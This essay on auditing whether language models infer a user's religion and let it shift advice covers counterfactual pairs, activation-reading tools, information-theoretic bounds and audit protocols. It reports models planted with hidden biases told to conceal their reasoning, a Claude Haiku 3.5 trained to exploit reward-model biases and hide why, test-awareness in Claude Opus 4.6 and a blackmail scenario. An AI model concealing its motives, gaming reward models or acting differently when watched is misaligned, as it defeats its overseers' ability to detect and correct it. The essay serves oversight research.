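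Even a perfect count applies only to the kind of chat in the sample. In the benchmark LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues found that changing demographic concepts, such as a job candidate's race, barely affected GPT-4o's predictions. They suggest that OpenAI's training may explain this. But GPT-4o did show racial bias in Karvonen and Marks's more realistic hiring prompts. The two results don't conflict, because the tasks were different, but a developer who had run only the first test could have wrongly concluded that race hardly affects GPT-4o's hiring decisions.

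### Whether a pair can differ only in religion

The writer with cousins visiting for the fasting month mentions eating before dawn and staying full until sunset. An auditor could make the writer Catholic by replacing "the fasting month" with "Lent" and changing nothing else. But Catholics don't usually fast from dawn to sunset in Lent, and that oddity might affect the model's response. If the auditor also removes the hours, the message makes sense again, but the writer is now asking for a different meal, so the recipe should change.

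Earlier benchmarks relied on people to make such edits. Toker and colleagues argue that the edited texts only approximate what the auditor wants, because nobody intervened in the process that produced the original. LIBERTy simulates that process:

1. Researchers draw a causal graph of the concepts behind a text, such as a job candidate's race, education and experience, and write an equation for how each depends on the others.
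2. A program draws values for the concepts. It also picks a template based on a real text and a persona for the author.
3. A language model writes the text from all of these.
4. To make the counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, keep the template, the persona and the random noise fixed, and let the change spread to every concept that depends on it. The language model then writes the text again.

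The effect of the change on the model under test, f, is the difference between its two predictions:

effect = f(new text) − f(original text)

Toker and colleagues call the result a structural counterfactual. It is meant to show what this person would have written if their religion had been different and everything that doesn't depend on religion had stayed the same. Its accuracy depends on the graph. If researchers omit the arrow from religion to volunteering, a CV changed from Muslim to Catholic will still list volunteering at a mosque's food bank. The model that writes the texts may also add its own stereotypes about how Muslims or Catholics write.

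A pair that differs by a small edit measures the response to a few words, while a structural counterfactual measures the response to everything that follows from religion, including topics and legitimate needs. If the answer changes under a structural counterfactual, the auditor can't tell whether the cause was an inferred religion or the topics and needs that go with it. If the answer stays the same, none of these changed that answer, unless their effects cancelled out.

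This makes structural pairs suitable for questions where religion should not affect the answer. An auditor can rewrite an earlier chat as a Muslim and as a Catholic might have written it, then end both versions with the same question about a starting salary. Pairs cannot show whether a model used religion in answering a request for a recipe, because a suitable answer depends on something that differs between the two people.

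Automated edits need checking. Arcuschin and colleagues used a second language model to look for edits that changed more than the intended factor, and it rejected 42% of the candidate factors. Some unlikely combinations still passed this check, such as an applicant with the Hispanic name Miguel Garcia and a Hindu affiliation.

### What internal readings can miss

Researchers can look inside the model instead of trying to test every kind of chat, but a failed probe doesn't establish that the attribute is absent, since another kind of probe might find it.

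Tools that describe activations in words have the same limitation. Anthropic warns that activation oracles are "not exhaustive", since they only answer questions that someone thinks to ask. Natural language autoencoders don't need a question, but their descriptions also leave out part of each activation.

In an Anthropic study of how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was in a safety test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and checked whether any mentioned a test. On ten of 16 sets of tests, more than 5% of responses had such a description. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote about being tested, so the descriptions picked up something that its written answers left out.

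But the result was reversed in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, where the model's responses mentioned a possible test more often than the descriptions did. The sample was 50 tokens from a response of several thousand, so it could easily skip the relevant sentence. Even descriptions taken right next to that sentence did not mention a test. The method missed a thought that the model had written down, so it could also miss a belief about religion that the model never states.

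Whether an auditor finds an attribute can also depend on which layer they read. In a model with a planted secret motive, descriptions from just before the middle layer mentioned the motive, while descriptions from two thirds of the way through mentioned only its symptoms.

An auditor can also use a description to intervene on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of Opus 4.6's plan to end a couplet with "rabbit" so that the planned ending was "mouse". They converted both versions back into activations and steered the model by the difference. The rhyme changed about half the time. An auditor could similarly replace "Muslim" with "Catholic" in a description and see whether the suggested salary changes. A change would be good evidence that the model uses something close to religion, but no change would be only weak evidence that it doesn't, because the method often failed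 even on a rhyme that the model was clearly planning.

### When the internal state contains nothing about the attribute

There is one internal condition that would rule out every route from religion to the answer. Let A be the writer's religion and h the model's entire internal state, at every token and every layer. The answer Y depends on the writer only through h, so

I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; h)

If the state is statistically independent of religion, the right-hand side is zero and the answers can't reveal or depend on who is Muslim. This holds for every probe and later layer, however complex. Independence is a stricter condition than the developer needs, since a model could encode religion and never use it.

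The condition also rules out most of what makes a chatbot useful. Suppose half of all users are Muslim, 40% of Muslim users and 2% of the others ask about prayer times, and a model's internal state records only whether the user asked about them. The uncertainty about whether a user is Muslim is 1 bit, and that record removes about 0.19 bits of it. To bring the 0.19 down to zero, the model would have to be unable to tell a question about prayer times from any other question. The same conflict limits the erasure method of Simai and colleagues.

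A weaker condition allows for legitimate needs. If R is everything the user's request properly calls for, the auditor could require

I(A; h | R) = 0

Among people who make the same request, the state would then contain no further information about religion. But someone has to decide what belongs in R, and in the recipe example that is the only point in dispute. The model would also have to discard anything the user had mentioned earlier that indicated their religion, even if the user later wanted to return to it.

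Neither condition covers guesses that are no better than chance. A model that assigned religions to users at random, and suggested lower salaries to those it had labelled Muslim, would pass a test based on users' real religions because its state would be independent of them. It would still be treating people differently because of a religion it had assumed.

Nobody can measure this independence directly in a large model either. Auditors have to estimate it from a limited number of chats, using tools that look for particular kinds of dependence, so they can again report only that their tools found none.

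### Hiding an attribute and sending auditors to find it

An audit that finds nothing is stronger evidence if the same auditors usually detect hidden behaviours when they exist. Researchers can measure the auditors' detection rate by building models with a known hidden behaviour and checking how often the auditors find it.

Arcuschin and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour or disfavour applicants based on one of 20 factors. In 40 of the 80 cases, the instructions also told the model to keep the factor out of its reasoning. The search found 34 of these 40 biases (85%) and got the direction right each time. It missed the other six because its check for mentions of the factor was triggered by related words in ordinary financial reasoning. With only 40 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be 75%.

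The rate determines how much a clean audit should reassure anyone. Take an auditor who thinks beforehand that there is a 30% chance that a model uses religion. If the method catches 85% of such models and never raises a false alarm, the chance after a clean audit is

(0.30 × 0.15) / (0.30 × 0.15 + 0.70) ≈ 6%

If the method catches only 40% of them, the chance falls only to about 20%.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a harder case, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to write answers that would score highly with a reward model, the program that grades answers during training. The model had been trained on text about a fictional Oxford study listing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal the reason. An AI agent then investigated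 the model, and succeeded if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without seeing any of the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found a description that called this a known bias of reward models. However, the autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. An auditor checking whether a model uses a user attribute needs to find the habit itself, such as suggesting lower salaries after a question about prayer times.

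The agents did better when they could search only the documents from the first stage of training. When they could search everything, they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected to find the cause, and missed the Oxford study in the first stage.

Activation oracles also did well at finding planted secrets. But none of these audits involved planting the behaviour at issue here, which is inferring religion from an unrelated chat and letting it affect later advice. Secret instructions to favour one group may also produce larger and more regular effects than ordinary training does, which would make the planted biases easier to find.

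According to Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A developer therefore can't guarantee that a model isn't using a writer's religion just because such a monitor flags nothing.

### An audit protocol and the claim it supports

The methods fail in different ways, so an audit can use each for what it does best. Internal readings and written reasoning help auditors decide where to look, and random pairs help them set a limit. Planted models measure how much the search is likely to miss. An audit of whether a model uses religion in salary advice could proceed as follows.

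1. **Fix the claim.** The developer names the model version, the attribute, the questions and the population of chats. It also sets the smallest change that counts, for example $500.
2. **Write the claim as a program.** The program builds the pairs, runs the model and reports the changes, so that anyone with access can repeat the test.
3. **Search for failures.** Auditors look for chats that break the claim, with leads from written reasoning, probes and activation descriptions. The developer may fix the causes, but should not reward the model for keeping a monitor quiet, because training against a monitor can make it less trustworthy.
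4. **Freeze the model and draw new pairs at random.** They come from real chats that played no part in the search. Auditors rewrite the cues to religion, leave the final question unchanged and switch off the model's randomness.
5. **Test the internal route.** Where a probe finds a representation of the user's religion, auditors copy it from one chat into another, at its natural size, and check whether the salary changes.
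6. **Audit the auditors.** A separate team mixes unaltered copies of the model with copies that it has trained to use religion. The auditors repeat the search without knowing which are which.

In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes a way to automate the second and third steps. One of his example questions is whether a model treats users differently once it infers something about their identity. His team at Transluce plans to train an assistant that turns such questions into short programs and then searches for inputs that make a program return a large gap. This is still a research plan, with no results yet for this question.

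The fourth step needs enough pairs for each kind of cue. Suppose the auditors choose six kinds: names, dialect, festivals, food, earlier topics and saved memories. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of changed answers is below 0.1% for all six at once, they need about 4,800 independent pairs of each kind, or roughly 29,000 in total, with no changed answers. That is feasible, since Kearney and colleagues gave each of their models more than four million prompts.

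In the sixth step, most of the altered copies should react to cues outside the auditors' list, to test whether the search can find a cue that nobody had thought of. Random pairs would easily catch copies that react to listed cues. If a listed cue changed 0.2% of a copy's answers, at least one of 4,800 pairs would almost certainly reveal the change. If the auditors find all 20 copies that react to unlisted cues, they can be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than 14% of similar copies.

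A model could pass all six steps and still infer users' religion. At a million such chats a day, it could also still change up to 1,000 salaries. After a clean audit, the developer could make this claim, until the next update to the model:

> When this version of the model answers a salary question after an English chat like those sampled, changing any one of six listed kinds of cue to the user's religion shifts the suggested salary by more than $500 in fewer than 0.1% of chats (95% confidence). Copying the model's representation of religion from one tested chat to another never shifted the suggestion by more than $500. Auditors using the same search found all 20 models that a separate team had secretly trained to respond to other cues.
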